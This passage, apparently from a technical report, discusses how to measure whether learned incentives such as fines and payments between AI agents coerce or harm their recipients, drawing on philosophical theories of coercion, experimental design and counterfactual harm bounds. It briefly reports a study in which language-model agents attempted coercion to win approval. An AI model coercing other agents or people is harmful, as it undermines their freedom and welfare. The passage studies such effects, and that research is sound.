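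In the worked cases, where the baseline is −2, this test compares the baseline with what the recipient gets if it refuses. That is −3.5 under the fine, 1.5 below the baseline, and −2 under the payment, equal to the baseline. The welfare effect compares the baseline with the recipient's actual outcome, so the two results can differ, but both depend on a correct baseline.

Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but an example of his, quoted by Kiener, shows that these words can support different baselines. A slave owner usually beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip the next morning's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because it gives the slave a way to avoid a beating, but it is a threat compared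 with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

The recipient does not always prefer the moral baseline. Zimmerman discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 begins to demand a disagreeable task as well. If morality requires the supplier to sell nothing, the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that becomes the baseline and the new demand is a threat.

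The main objection to Nozick's rule is that it relies on preference. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences decide which baseline to use when the two differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the two agree. The encyclopedia replies that people can want almost anything. Customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that disconnects people for not paying would be making a coercive threat. This reply also supports Nozick's rule, which uses preferences only to choose between what usually happens and what ought to happen.

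For an agent whose only stake is reward, the rule means taking the higher of two numbers. If both agents ought to cooperate, the baseline in the fine case becomes −1 and the effect becomes −2. The higher baseline always makes the incentives look worse, so an experimenter who adopts the rule should report the result under both baselines.

### When the penalty has become normal

The slave case ends with the same payoffs as the fine case. Suppose the giver has long fined the recipient 1.5 in every round, whatever it did. The recipient's best policy is to defect, which leaves it with −3.5. The giver then starts to waive the fine whenever the recipient cooperates, so the recipient now gets −3 for cooperating and −3.5 for defecting.

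The new arrangement improves on the recipient's own record by 0.5, and refusing it leaves the recipient no worse off than usual. Under an expected-course baseline, it is therefore a beneficial offer. Relative to the retrained baseline, however, the arrangement leaves the recipient worse off by 1.

A baseline taken from past behaviour can go wrong without such a harsh history. Imagine a monitoring tool that treats the recipient's average past reward as normal and moves that average a fraction ρ of the way towards each new reward. The average stands at −2 when the fine begins, and the recipient complies from then on for −3 a round. After t rounds the measured effect is

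−(1 − ρ)^t.

With ρ at 0.01, the effect is −0.37 after 100 rounds and between −0.01 and 0 after 500. It shrinks only because the baseline has moved, and the recipient is just as badly off as in the first round.

The frozen switch-off has a related fault, because it holds fixed a recipient policy that the penalty has already shaped. Retraining avoids both problems, since the agents learn in an environment where the penalty never existed. In the slave case, retraining reaches the same answer as the moral baseline without a moral premise, because it removes the whole history of beatings. Withdrawing only the owner's latest proposal would leave the slave facing his usual beating.

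Retraining the agents without the incentive channel removes a penalty from the baseline only if the penalty came through that channel. A giver that can do the same damage with its ordinary actions in the base game can keep doing it after retraining. Agents that start from parameters learned under earlier penalties will also carry some of the effect of those penalties into the new baseline.

### Wertheimer and what the recipient is owed

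Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) developed the most influential theory with a moral baseline, drawing on American legal reasoning about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test has two parts. The proposer must indicate that refusing will leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, often by violating its rights. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. This second condition also requires a moral judgment, because someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet still be expected to refuse to commit murder.

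A moral baseline catches cases of coercion that an expected-course baseline misses. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer, gives the example of someone who will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. The swimmer would otherwise drown, so paying is a gain relative to the expected course. But if the rescuer has a duty to help, paying leaves the swimmer worse off than he ought to be.

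Zimmerman objects that this makes the idea of coercion redundant. People who argue over whether low wages coerce workers believe that coercion would count against those wages. If they first had to settle whether the wages were unjust, whether they were also coercive would no longer matter. He also thinks that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a theory based on earlier breaches of duty gives the wrong explanation. Kiener reports the further objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce legitimately.

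Defenders of the moral baseline reply that it matches ordinary judgments better. An employer who threatens to fire a worker for refusing sex coerces her, while one who threatens to fire her for neglecting her duties does not, although the sanction is the same. They add that pressure often has to be wrongful before it can invalidate consent or excuse what someone did. Wertheimer's own position is more flexible than the objections suggest, since he held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim.

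The moral baseline is hard to apply to a learned incentive function because the base game assigns payoffs but not rights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is unclear whether the recipient is entitled to −1, because both players could have had it, or only to −2. An agent that a regulator fines for overfishing may have no right to the profits from overfishing.

*Beneficent Intelligence* offers one possible formal standard of entitlement for people. One of its conditions for a permissible interaction is that the person keeps at least one way of living that meets a minimum for every basic capability. A rough equivalent for rewards would require at least one of the recipient's options to stay at or above a floor. With the floor at −2.5, the payment passes, since even a recipient that refuses it gets −2. The fine fails, because complying gives −3 and refusing gives −3.5. With the floor at −3.2, the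 fine passes as well. Somebody has to justify the choice of floor on grounds other than training data.

### Feinberg and the pressure of the choice

In Joel Feinberg's best-known example, from 1986, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for treatment that will save a poor woman's child if and only if she has sex with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill, and his proposal gives the woman an option she did not have before. Feinberg nevertheless held that the offer coerces her because, as Kiener explains, she must comply "or else suffer an unacceptable consequence".

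Feinberg needs a baseline to call the proposal an offer, but not to call it coercive. He judges coercion by how bad the woman considers her alternatives and how much pressure they put on her. *Coercion and coercive offers* reports that he called the case a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer". Wertheimer thought there was no single right answer to whether the proposal was an offer or a threat, because different baselines give different answers. According to the handout, their disagreement is mostly a matter of terminology.

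The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems for Feinberg's account. An extremely tempting offer could count as coercive if it creates enough pressure, and so could a trivial threat to someone with an unusual fear, such as a dread of being patted on the back. One reply to the first problem is that a comfortable person who turns down a fortune is still comfortable, so refusing has no unacceptable consequence. A reply to the second is that if the question is whether someone consented freely, their own fears seem more relevant than an average person's. Neither reply would satisfy Zimmerman, who treats exploiting misfortune as a separate wrong and calls an offer coercive only if the proposer actively keeps the recipient from a better position.

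In a numerical version of the example, a recipient gets −100 on its own, and the giver raises this to −50 if it complies. Its welfare rises by 50 compared with both the retrained and the refusal baseline. The pressure to comply is also 50, a hundred times the 0.5 in the fine case. Strong pressure therefore doesn't imply a loss of welfare, and the recipient in the fine case suffers a loss even though the pressure is slight. An experimenter can use the +50 to judge whether the incentives did harm, but not to conclude that the recipient had much of a choice. Reporting the gap between complying and refusing alongside the welfare effect guards against that mistake.

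### Which baseline to use

Wertheimer's advice to fit the baseline to the claim also applies to experiments. An operator considering cutting the channel in a running system needs the frozen switch-off for the first moments, and then the version in which the recipient adapts. The refusal baseline helps predict whether the recipient will keep complying. A designer who wants to promise every participant a minimum can use the security level, as long as nobody can do too much damage in the base game. Removing the giver suits decisions about whether to admit it to a shared environment, and mutual cooperation is useful in arguments over how to divide the gains.

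The retrained baseline is a sensible default for testing whether learned incentives left a recipient worse off than it would have been without them. Comparing against this baseline captures both the fines the recipient pays and what the recipient gives up to avoid them. The baseline also lets every agent adapt and doesn't require a theory of what the recipient is owed.

But retraining may lead to different outcomes in different runs. In Schmid and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, only some of the runs without penalties ended in mutual defection. If a share q of runs ends in mutual cooperation and the rest in mutual defection, the average baseline is −2 + q with the payoffs used here, and the fine lowers the recipient's average payoff by 1 + q. Hammond and colleagues address the theoretical version of this problem by checking whether a claim holds in every Nash equilibrium, a set of policies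 in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. An experimenter can approximate this by reporting the range of effects across training runs as well as the average.

The retrained agents may also find a substitute for the channel. In a repeated game, a giver without fines can learn to punish a defection by defecting in the next round. The baseline then also contains a threat, so the comparison measures only what the channel added to the giver's power.

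The retrained baseline sets a low standard when the outcome without incentives is bad. When the giver funds the payment of 1.2 itself, the two agents together gain 1 over mutual defection; the giver keeps 0.8 and the recipient gets 0.2. If the payment is real income, the baseline correctly shows that the recipient benefits, but it cannot show whether 0.2 is a fair share. A giver can also exploit this baseline if it can make the base game worse for the recipient. Retraining removes every agent's incentives at once, so an experimenter with several givers needs further runs to tell which of them caused a loss.

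Retraining all the agents takes a lot of compute, and it may be impossible if they are already in use or belong to different companies. The closest substitute is to turn the channel off, keep the giver's policy fixed and retrain only the recipient. In the example with the fine, this gives the same loss of 1. If the channel has also changed how the giver plays the base game, this method leaves out that part of the effect.

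## Running the comparison with and without incentives

In a very small game, the experimenter can calculate a recipient's welfare with and without the incentives. In larger games, the experimenter has to estimate both values from training runs, whose results vary by chance and may differ between the two conditions for reasons unrelated to the incentives.

### Solving a small game

The experimenter finds the Nash equilibria of the base game from its payoff table, then adds the incentives to the table and finds the equilibria again. The effect of the incentives is the total reward at equilibrium with them minus the total without them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each version has a single equilibrium, so the calculation gives the familiar effects, −1 for the fine and +0.2 for the payment, with no sampling error.

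Many games have several equilibria. In one version of the Stag Hunt, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If incentives leave mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium, each player gains either 2 or nothing, depending on which equilibrium the pair would have reached without incentives. The payoffs alone do not determine which, so the experimenter should report both figures.

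These calculations take the incentives as given, but economists have studied players who choose the incentives themselves. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players make binding offers of payments that depend on how the others play. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing.

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask the same kind of question about players who leave the game to learning agents. Each player first fixes a payment policy, which sets what its agent pays the others after each outcome. The agents then play the game repeatedly. Kolumbus and colleagues assume only that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run an agent earns on average at least as much as the best single action would have earned against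 the same play by the others. An equilibrium is a set of payment policies in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

They prove that with two players, neither does worse in any such equilibrium than without payments. A player who did worse could send back every payment it received and make no others. The agents would then face the original rewards and learn what they would have learned without payments, so the player would recover the average it had without payments. Because the player could improve its result this way, the players could not have been in equilibrium.

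The proof depends on a player's ability to cancel what the other side does, but a recipient cannot cancel a fine by sending it back. Payments in the model are never negative, so the theorem does not cover fines. The fine case is an equilibrium in which the recipient loses, because the giver already earns 0, its maximum payoff in the base game, and the recipient does best by complying.

With three or more players the guarantee can fail even for payments, because two of them may pay each other to do something that hurts a third. In the paper's auctions, the third player is the seller, who takes no part in these payments. In one first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5. Without payments between them, the stronger bidder wins at a price of about 0.5. With payments, its best policy is to pay the weaker one 0.25 whenever the weaker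 one bids zero. The stronger bidder's average gain then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the weaker one's from 0 to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls by more than half. A study that measured only the two bidders would miss the seller's loss.

Kolumbus and colleagues also work out when a player profits by paying for a particular outcome. Let x be the outcome without payments and y the outcome the payer wants. Paying is worthwhile exactly when

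W(y) − W(x) > Σⱼ [Bⱼ(y) − uⱼ(x)],

where W is the total payoff, uⱼ(x) is what agent j earns without payments, and Bⱼ(y) is the most it could earn by choosing its own best action while the others play their parts in y. The sum runs over everyone except the payer. The payer has to bring each agent up to Bⱼ(y), or that agent would do something else.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the giver wants to defect while the recipient cooperates. The total rises from −4 to −3, and the recipient needs only the −2 it could get by defecting, which is what it gets now. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the giver profits. If the giver wants mutual cooperation instead, the total rises by 2, but the recipient could get 0 by defecting against a cooperator, which is also 2 more than it gets now, so the giver gains nothing. A self-interested giver therefore buys one-sided cooperation, as in the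 payment case, and can keep nearly all of the gain by paying slightly more than 1.

This changes if the recipient can send incentives too. It would then do better by offering the giver slightly more than 1 to cooperate. Both agents would cooperate, the two incentives would nearly cancel, and the recipient would end up near −1. Yang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own algorithm, that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. An experiment in which both agents can send incentives therefore can't establish how a one-way channel affects its recipient.

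The theory also assumes that payment policies stay fixed while the agents learn, but LIO adjusts its incentives as often as the recipient adjusts its policy. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the recipient averaged less than 0, the reward it could have earned by staying put. A no-regret learner could not keep doing worse than that. Before relying on the two-player guarantee, an experimenter should check whether any single action would have earned the recipient more than it got.

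### Training matched populations

When the game is too large to solve, the experimenter trains one set of populations with the incentive channel and another without it. The environment, network sizes, learning rates, discount factor and exploration schedule should be the same in both. Tuning should not favor either set. If the experimenter spends weeks finding settings that suit the agents with incentives and then reuses them for the baseline, the baseline agents may do badly only because the settings don't suit them.

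LIO plays two episodes for each update of the recipient's policy, while an ordinary learner needs only one. If both arms ran the same number of episodes, the recipient in the LIO arm would get half as many updates. It is better to match the number of updates to the recipient's policy, or to train both arms until learning has settled.

Even equal numbers of updates may not bring the arms to the same stage of learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pull on the recipient's policy toward cooperation is proportional to c − d − 1, which is −1 without incentives, 0.5 under the fine and 0.2 under the payment. A simple learner that starts from even odds therefore needs twice as many updates to learn to cooperate under the fine as to learn to defect without incentives, and five times as many under the payment. If the experimenter stops when the baseline has settled, the recipient under the fine may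 still be defecting often and being fined, so the comparison would overstate the lasting loss.

A workable stopping rule is to train both arms until each recipient's average return changes by less than a small threshold over a long window, then train both for as long again and check that the gap between them holds. The experimenter should fix the threshold and the window in advance. The results should also include runs that never settle, because incentives that keep a recipient's return swinging up and down have affected that recipient.

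After training, the experimenter freezes the policies and plays many evaluation episodes, recording each recipient's environment reward and incentives separately. The experimenter then compares each recipient's averages between the arms with and without incentives.

### A placebo for the channel

Removing the channel also changes things other than the incentives. If fining is an action in the giver's policy, for instance, an untrained giver in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually cooperates a third of the time instead of half. The recipient's partner therefore behaves differently from the first episode, before the recipient could have learned anything from fines. The giver also uses part of its exploration on fining, so it learns more slowly about the base game.

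A separate incentive function avoids this problem but can create others. If it shares layers with the giver's policy, training one changes the other. It may also draw extra random numbers, so that two runs with the same seed diverge for reasons unrelated to the incentives themselves.

A placebo channel controls for these side effects. The giver keeps the same networks, actions and training steps, but the environment discards every incentive before it reaches the recipient's reward. The experiment then has three arms, and the overall effect splits into two parts:

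live channel − no channel = (live channel − placebo) + (placebo − no channel).

Suppose the recipient averages −1.7 with no channel, −1.9 with the placebo and −3 with the live channel. Of the total loss of 1.3, 1.1 comes from the incentives and 0.2 from adding the channel itself. If the placebo and no-channel conditions give the same result, later experiments can drop one of them.

The experimenter has to decide whether sending a discarded incentive still reduces the giver's reward. Keeping the reduction makes the placebo more like the real channel, but a giver that loses reward and gets nothing back will soon stop sending incentives. From then on the placebo resembles having no channel, so it mostly controls for what happens early in training.

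Some changes in the giver's learning are real effects of the incentive channel, and the comparison should count them. For example, the giver may learn to defect because its fines have made the recipient compliant, which harms the recipient. Comparing against the placebo counts this harm, because a giver whose fines never arrive has no compliant recipient to exploit.

### When runs settle in different equilibria

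Identical agents can learn different behaviour from different random seeds, so an average over runs can describe an outcome that never occurred. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) illustrate this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, where they add a planning agent to three two-player games and train ten runs for each condition. The planner gives rewards and penalties of up to 3. It looks one step ahead at the players' updates to learn how to raise the sum of their payoffs.

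In one version the planner could only move reward from one player to the other. In the Stag Hunt this produced mutual cooperation 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Those figures fit seven runs that cooperated about 99% of the time and three that almost never did, in which case no run was near the average.

Their results for Chicken raise a different problem. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2.

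Without the planner, both players cooperated only 3.7% of the time, and their payoffs summed to 5.44. These figures imply that one player cooperated while the other defected about 94% of the time. Since the players choose independently, one must nearly always have cooperated and the other nearly always defected. With the planner, both cooperated 99% of the time and earned about 3 each. Leaving aside the planner's rewards and penalties, the player who would have cooperated alone gained about 1, and the one who would have defected lost about 0.5.

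If chance decides who gets the better role, averaging player 1's payoff over all the runs hides this loss, and both players would appear to gain about 0.28. It helps to sort the players by payoff within each run, then compare the higher earners across the two arms, and likewise the lower earners. A plot with one point for every run and recipient is better still, because readers can see the clusters.

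A mixture of equilibria in the baseline can also reverse a verdict. When a share q of the baseline runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma reach mutual cooperation, the payment of 1.2 changes the recipient's average total reward by

−1.8 − (−2 + q) = 0.2 − q.

The payment is beneficial on average if fewer than a fifth of the baseline runs cooperate and harmful if more do.

### How many runs to train

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs. Let δ be the true difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation across runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

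runs per arm ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ².

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per arm, or 64 with the small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data. Five runs per arm can reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.8 standard deviations, or about 2 with the same correction.

The formula concerns averages, but a small experiment may also miss rare bad outcomes. If one run in ten ends badly for the recipient, the chance that n runs include no bad outcome is 0.9ⁿ.

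| Runs per arm | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection, in standard deviations | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Baumann and colleagues used ten runs per condition, as did the *PIMbot* study of robots. Smith and colleagues used 100 runs per condition in most of their settings, but their language models were already trained, so each run required only a conversation.

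Ten runs were plenty for Baumann and colleagues' main result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner raised the players' joint payoff from 2.02 to 5.98, and the standard deviation in each arm was 0.003 or less. Other learning rules are much noisier. When the planner had to estimate the effect of its incentives from sampled play instead of computing it exactly, the standard deviation of mutual cooperation in the same game rose from 0.1 to 20 percentage points. The experimenter can get a rough estimate of the spread from a few pilot runs in each arm before deciding how many runs to do.

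Small effects near a tipping point take many runs to establish. Suppose 30% of baseline runs reach mutual cooperation, so the payment lowers the recipient's average by 0.1. To show that the share is above the critical 20%, with the same error rates, the experimenter would need roughly 137 baseline runs. Ten runs, three of which reach mutual cooperation, would not be enough to determine the sign of the effect.

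The sample size is the number of independent training runs. A million evaluation episodes from a single trained population measure that population very precisely, but they don't measure how results vary across seeds. Agents that trained together are not independent observations either. Five runs per arm is therefore a small sample, and a statistically insignificant difference between the arms is weak evidence that the incentives were harmless. A confidence interval shows how large a loss the data still allow.

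### Switching the incentives off after training

Baumann and colleagues also switched their planner off after 4,000 episodes and let the players learn for another 4,000. The players can adapt, which the frozen switch-off doesn't allow, but unlike in the retrained baseline, they start from policies that the incentives have already shaped.

| Mutual cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
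|---|---|---|---|
| Never a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After the switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma and held in the Stag Hunt. It partly survived in Chicken, where the runs varied widely. Baumann and colleagues explain that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the Stag Hunt, so players who cooperate there have no reason to stop. The Stag Hunt result fits Kolumbus and colleagues' theory, which implies that the long-run cost of steering learners to an existing equilibrium falls to zero.

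The Stag Hunt shows that a switch-off can mismeasure the effect of incentives on welfare. The players kept earning about 3 each after the planner was removed, so comparing the periods before and after its removal would show no effect. Yet each was about 2 better off than players who never had a planner. Further learning doesn't correct the error here, because the incentives had moved the players to a self-sustaining equilibrium. Incentives that push recipients into a bad equilibrium could cause equally lasting harm, which a switch-off would also miss.

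In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players almost never cooperated together after the switch-off, yet their joint payoff was 2.60, well above the 2.02 of players who never had a planner. Given the game's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 otherwise), one player must have been cooperating alone in about 29% of play. A lone cooperator gets 0, less than it would get from mutual defection, so the player that was slower to give up cooperating did worse, even though the total was higher. This state was probably temporary, because defecting always gives a player a higher payoff. A few thousand more episodes might well have ended it, which is a good reason to check for convergence after a switch-off as well as before.

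### Punishment among language-model agents

The comparison is easier when agents don't learn between games, because the experimenter can rerun the game from the start with and without the channel. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, did this with six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5. Groups of four agents played a public-goods game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. In the punishment condition, agents could then assign one another up to 10 points, each of which took 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target.

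In comparable experiments with people, punishment raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among Teo's agents, punishment lowered contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo reports no standard errors for these differences. The study used 24 groups per setting to match the human data. With that many groups, the smallest detectable effect under the formula above is about 0.8 between-group standard deviations.

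These figures are contributions, but the agents' welfare depends on their earnings. If all four agents contribute the same amount g, each earns 20 + 0.6g before any punishment. The fall in contributions therefore reduced each agent's earnings by between about 0.15 and 1.4 tokens in the final round. Punishment could easily have reduced them more, since each agent would lose 4 tokens if every agent gave and received a single point. For people, contributing 12 more tokens each raises each player's earnings by 7.2 tokens, and giving and receiving an average of 1.8 points per player per round would cancel that gain. Earnings after punishment would have shown the net effect on welfare, although some of the punishment is missing from the data because the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer.

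The study also lacks a placebo. Teo tried four names for the sanction ("punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points"), found no consistent pattern and concluded that the sanction's economic cost, not its name, had depressed cooperation. But all four versions removed tokens. Agents in the punishment condition also had a second decision to make in every round and more text to read, either of which might have changed their contributions. A version in which agents assign points they know are worthless would test whether the extra decision and text had an effect.

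### Having a channel and using it

Some givers never learn to use their channel, so an experimenter can measure the channel's average effect or look only at the runs where the giver used it to coerce. To estimate the average effect, the experimenter compares all the runs with a channel to all the runs without one. Because the experimenter decided which runs got a channel, nothing else should differ systematically between the two groups. Selecting only the runs with coercion can introduce other differences, since whatever led the giver to coerce may also affect the recipient's reward.

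Suppose that 30% of pairs would reach mutual cooperation without a channel, and that givers in exactly those pairs never start fining. The other 70% end up in the fine case. The recipient then averages −2.4 with the channel and −1.7 without it, so the channel lowers its average payoff by 0.7. In the runs with fines, the recipient gets −3. Comparing this with the baseline average of −1.7 gives a loss of 1.3, which is too large because the baseline includes the pairs that would have cooperated anyway. The recipients in the runs with fines would have had −2 without the channel, so they lost only 1.

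Dividing the average effect by the share of runs with fines gives the right answer, −0.7 / 0.7 = −1, but only if the channel makes no difference in runs where the giver doesn't use it. The placebo arm partly tests this condition.

In Smith and colleagues' experiments, coercion raised approval by 15.0 percentage points in the runs selected because an agent attempted coercion, but by only 5.7 points across all the runs assigned to coercion.

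The experimenter also needs to test whether the giver used the channel. Counting the fines it imposed late in training would miss the most successful threats, as the frozen switch-off does. A better test is to give the incentive function examples of defection and record the penalty it would impose.

### Estimating the baseline from logs

When retraining is impossible, off-policy evaluation can recover part of the answer from records of past play. It estimates how well one policy would have done from data that another policy produced. The simplest method gives each recorded episode a weight:

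estimated return = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | oₜ) / μ(aₜ | oₜ).

Here μ is the policy the recipient followed, π is the policy of interest, and Gᵢ is the return in episode i. Episodes that π would have produced more often than μ get more weight.

Suppose the recipient in the fine case still defects in 10% of rounds, and the log records its environment reward separately from the fines. To estimate what the recipient would earn if it always defected with the channel off, we give each recorded defection a weight of 10 and each cooperation a weight of 0. The estimate is 0.1 · 10 · (−2) = −2, which is correct if the giver keeps defecting.

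Longer episodes make this much harder. Over five rounds, only one episode in 100,000 would consist entirely of defections, and that episode would have a weight of 100,000. If the threat works so well that the recipient never defects, the log contains no information about defecting.

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) learns value estimates from stored experience, which avoids multiplying these ratios. Its central regulator designs incentives and estimates the value of every action for each agent under environment reward alone, under total reward and under the group's combined reward. The learning rule penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which pulls the estimates towards the best actions found in the data. The regulator needs no access to the agents' parameters or learning algorithms. *IQ-Flow* uses the estimates to make cooperation the self-interested choice. An experimenter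 could also use those based on environment reward alone to help predict what a recipient would do, and earn, without incentives.

Both methods take the other agents' behaviour from the log, so at best they approximate the baseline in which the channel is off and only the recipient adapts. They cannot estimate what the giver would have learned if it had never had a channel. Even the narrower estimate may be wrong if the giver would respond to a long run of defections in ways that do not appear in the log.

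If the log contains too few defections, the operator can temporarily have the recipient defect at random in, say, 5% of rounds. In the case with a fine, each of those rounds lowers the recipient's payoff by 0.5 and the giver's by 2, which may be a small loss compared with retraining every agent.

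## Separating the harmed from the helped

The welfare effect is an average, so it can be positive even when many recipients lose. Suppose an experimenter could see how each of 100 matched cases turns out both with and without the incentive channel. The recipient gains 1 from the incentives in 60 cases and loses 1 in the other 40. The mean effect is +0.2, even though two in five recipients would have done better without the incentives.

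### Counterfactual harm and benefit

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives harm and benefit separate formal definitions. It starts from a common view in philosophy that an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Its definition compares the action with a default action that the analyst has to specify. For an incentive function, the natural default is to have no channel, though the analyst could choose another.

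Let W be the recipient's welfare in a case with the incentives, and let B be the welfare it would have had in the same case under the default. Then

expected harm = E[max(0, B − W)],

expected benefit = E[max(0, W − B)].

The first formula, for expected harm, counts only the cases in which the recipient would have done better without the incentives, and the second, for expected benefit, counts only those in which it would have done worse. In the 100 cases, the expected harm is 0.4 and the expected benefit is 0.6.

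In any single case, at least one of the two terms is zero, and the benefit minus the harm is W − B. Averaging over cases gives the theorem that Richens and colleagues prove:

expected benefit − expected harm = E[W] − E[B].

The right side is the welfare effect, so a value of +0.2 determines the difference between benefit and harm but not the size of either.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it, half of whom would have survived without treatment.

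| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived.

The payment of 1.2 can also cause harm that the mean hides. If a share q of baseline runs would have reached mutual cooperation, the recipients in those runs drop from −1 to −1.8, while the others rise from −2 to −1.8. The expected harm is 0.8q and the expected benefit is 0.2(1 − q). When q is 0.2, the mean effect is zero, but a fifth of recipients lose 0.8 each.

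A designer who cares more about losses than gains can subtract λ times the expected harm from the mean effect. In the 100 cases this leaves 0.2 − 0.4λ, so the incentives are worthwhile only if λ is below 0.5, which means a loss counts less than 1.5 times as much as an equal gain. Richens and colleagues applied this penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Reducing the dose slightly below the one with the greatest mean effect cut the expected harm by 90% and the mean effect by only 2%. A designer could look for a similar trade-off in the size of a fine or payment.

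### What separate training runs can establish

A training run either has the channel or doesn't, so the experimenter observes either W or B, never both. With enough runs, the experimenter can learn how often each return occurs in each arm, but not which baseline outcome belongs with which outcome under the incentives.

Suppose the recipient's return is −1 or −2 with equal chance in both arms. The mean effect is 0, but the expected harm could be any of the following:

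| How the outcomes match up | Cases that fall from −1 to −2 | Cases that rise from −2 to −1 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case ends the same way in both arms | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The outcomes are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Every case ends the opposite way | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

All three produce the same data, no matter how many runs the experimenter trains. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same problem for a website testing a new design. If half of users click with each design, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

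Data from separate groups can still limit the possibilities. With two possible outcomes, let s₀ be the share of baseline runs that end in the better one and s₁ the share of incentive runs that do. Kallus shows that the tightest limits are

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ share of cases harmed ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

A harmed case ends well without the incentives and badly with them, so the share of harmed cases cannot exceed the share that end well without the incentives or the share that end badly with them. If a smaller share end well with the incentives than without them, the share harmed is at least as large as that drop. Multiplying these upper and lower limits by the difference in value between the two outcomes gives the limits on expected harm, which here are 0 and 0.5.

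If the recipients in the 100 cases all get either −1 or −2, then s₀ is 0.4, s₁ is 0.6, and the harm lies between 0 and 0.4. These incentives harm 40 recipients, but separate runs could not distinguish them from incentives that harm nobody. Both medical treatments have limits of 0 and 0.2, so a trial of recovery rates could not distinguish them either.

Kallus also proves that the data determine the exact share harmed only if, among individuals who look alike, the outcome is constant in at least one arm. Effective incentives can meet this condition. If every run with the payment ends at −1.8, the baseline distribution is enough to calculate the harm. The planner in Chicken comes close to meeting it, since almost every run with the planner gave each player about 3. If chance decided which player would have taken the better role without the planner, the expected harm to a player was about 0.24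 and the expected benefit about 0.52.

When returns can take many values, the experimenter can find the limits on expected harm by sorting the returns in each arm. Pairing them in the same order, lowest with lowest, gives the smallest possible harm, and pairing them in opposite orders, lowest with highest, gives the largest. Suppose four baseline runs return −1, −1.5, −2 and −2.5, and four runs with incentives return −1, −1.2, −2.2 and −3. The mean effect is −0.1, and the expected harm lies between 0.175 and 0.675. With so few runs, these limits are rough estimates.

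Information about each case from before training can narrow the range considerably. Suppose half the runs use an open map and half a narrow one, and each return is again −1 or −2. On the open map, 90% of baseline runs and 10% of incentive runs end at −1. On the narrow map, 10% of baseline runs and 90% of incentive runs do. The overall mean effect is still 0, but the harm is between 0.8 and 0.9 on the open map and between 0 and 0.1 on the narrow one, so the overall harm must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. If 90% of runs on one map and 10% on the other had ended at −1 in both arms, the bounds on the overall harm would have been 0 and 0.1.

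The grouping must use features that the incentives cannot affect, such as the map or the recipient's starting position. Grouping runs by how often the recipient cooperated late in training would mix the cause with its effect.

### Why shared random seeds don't solve the problem

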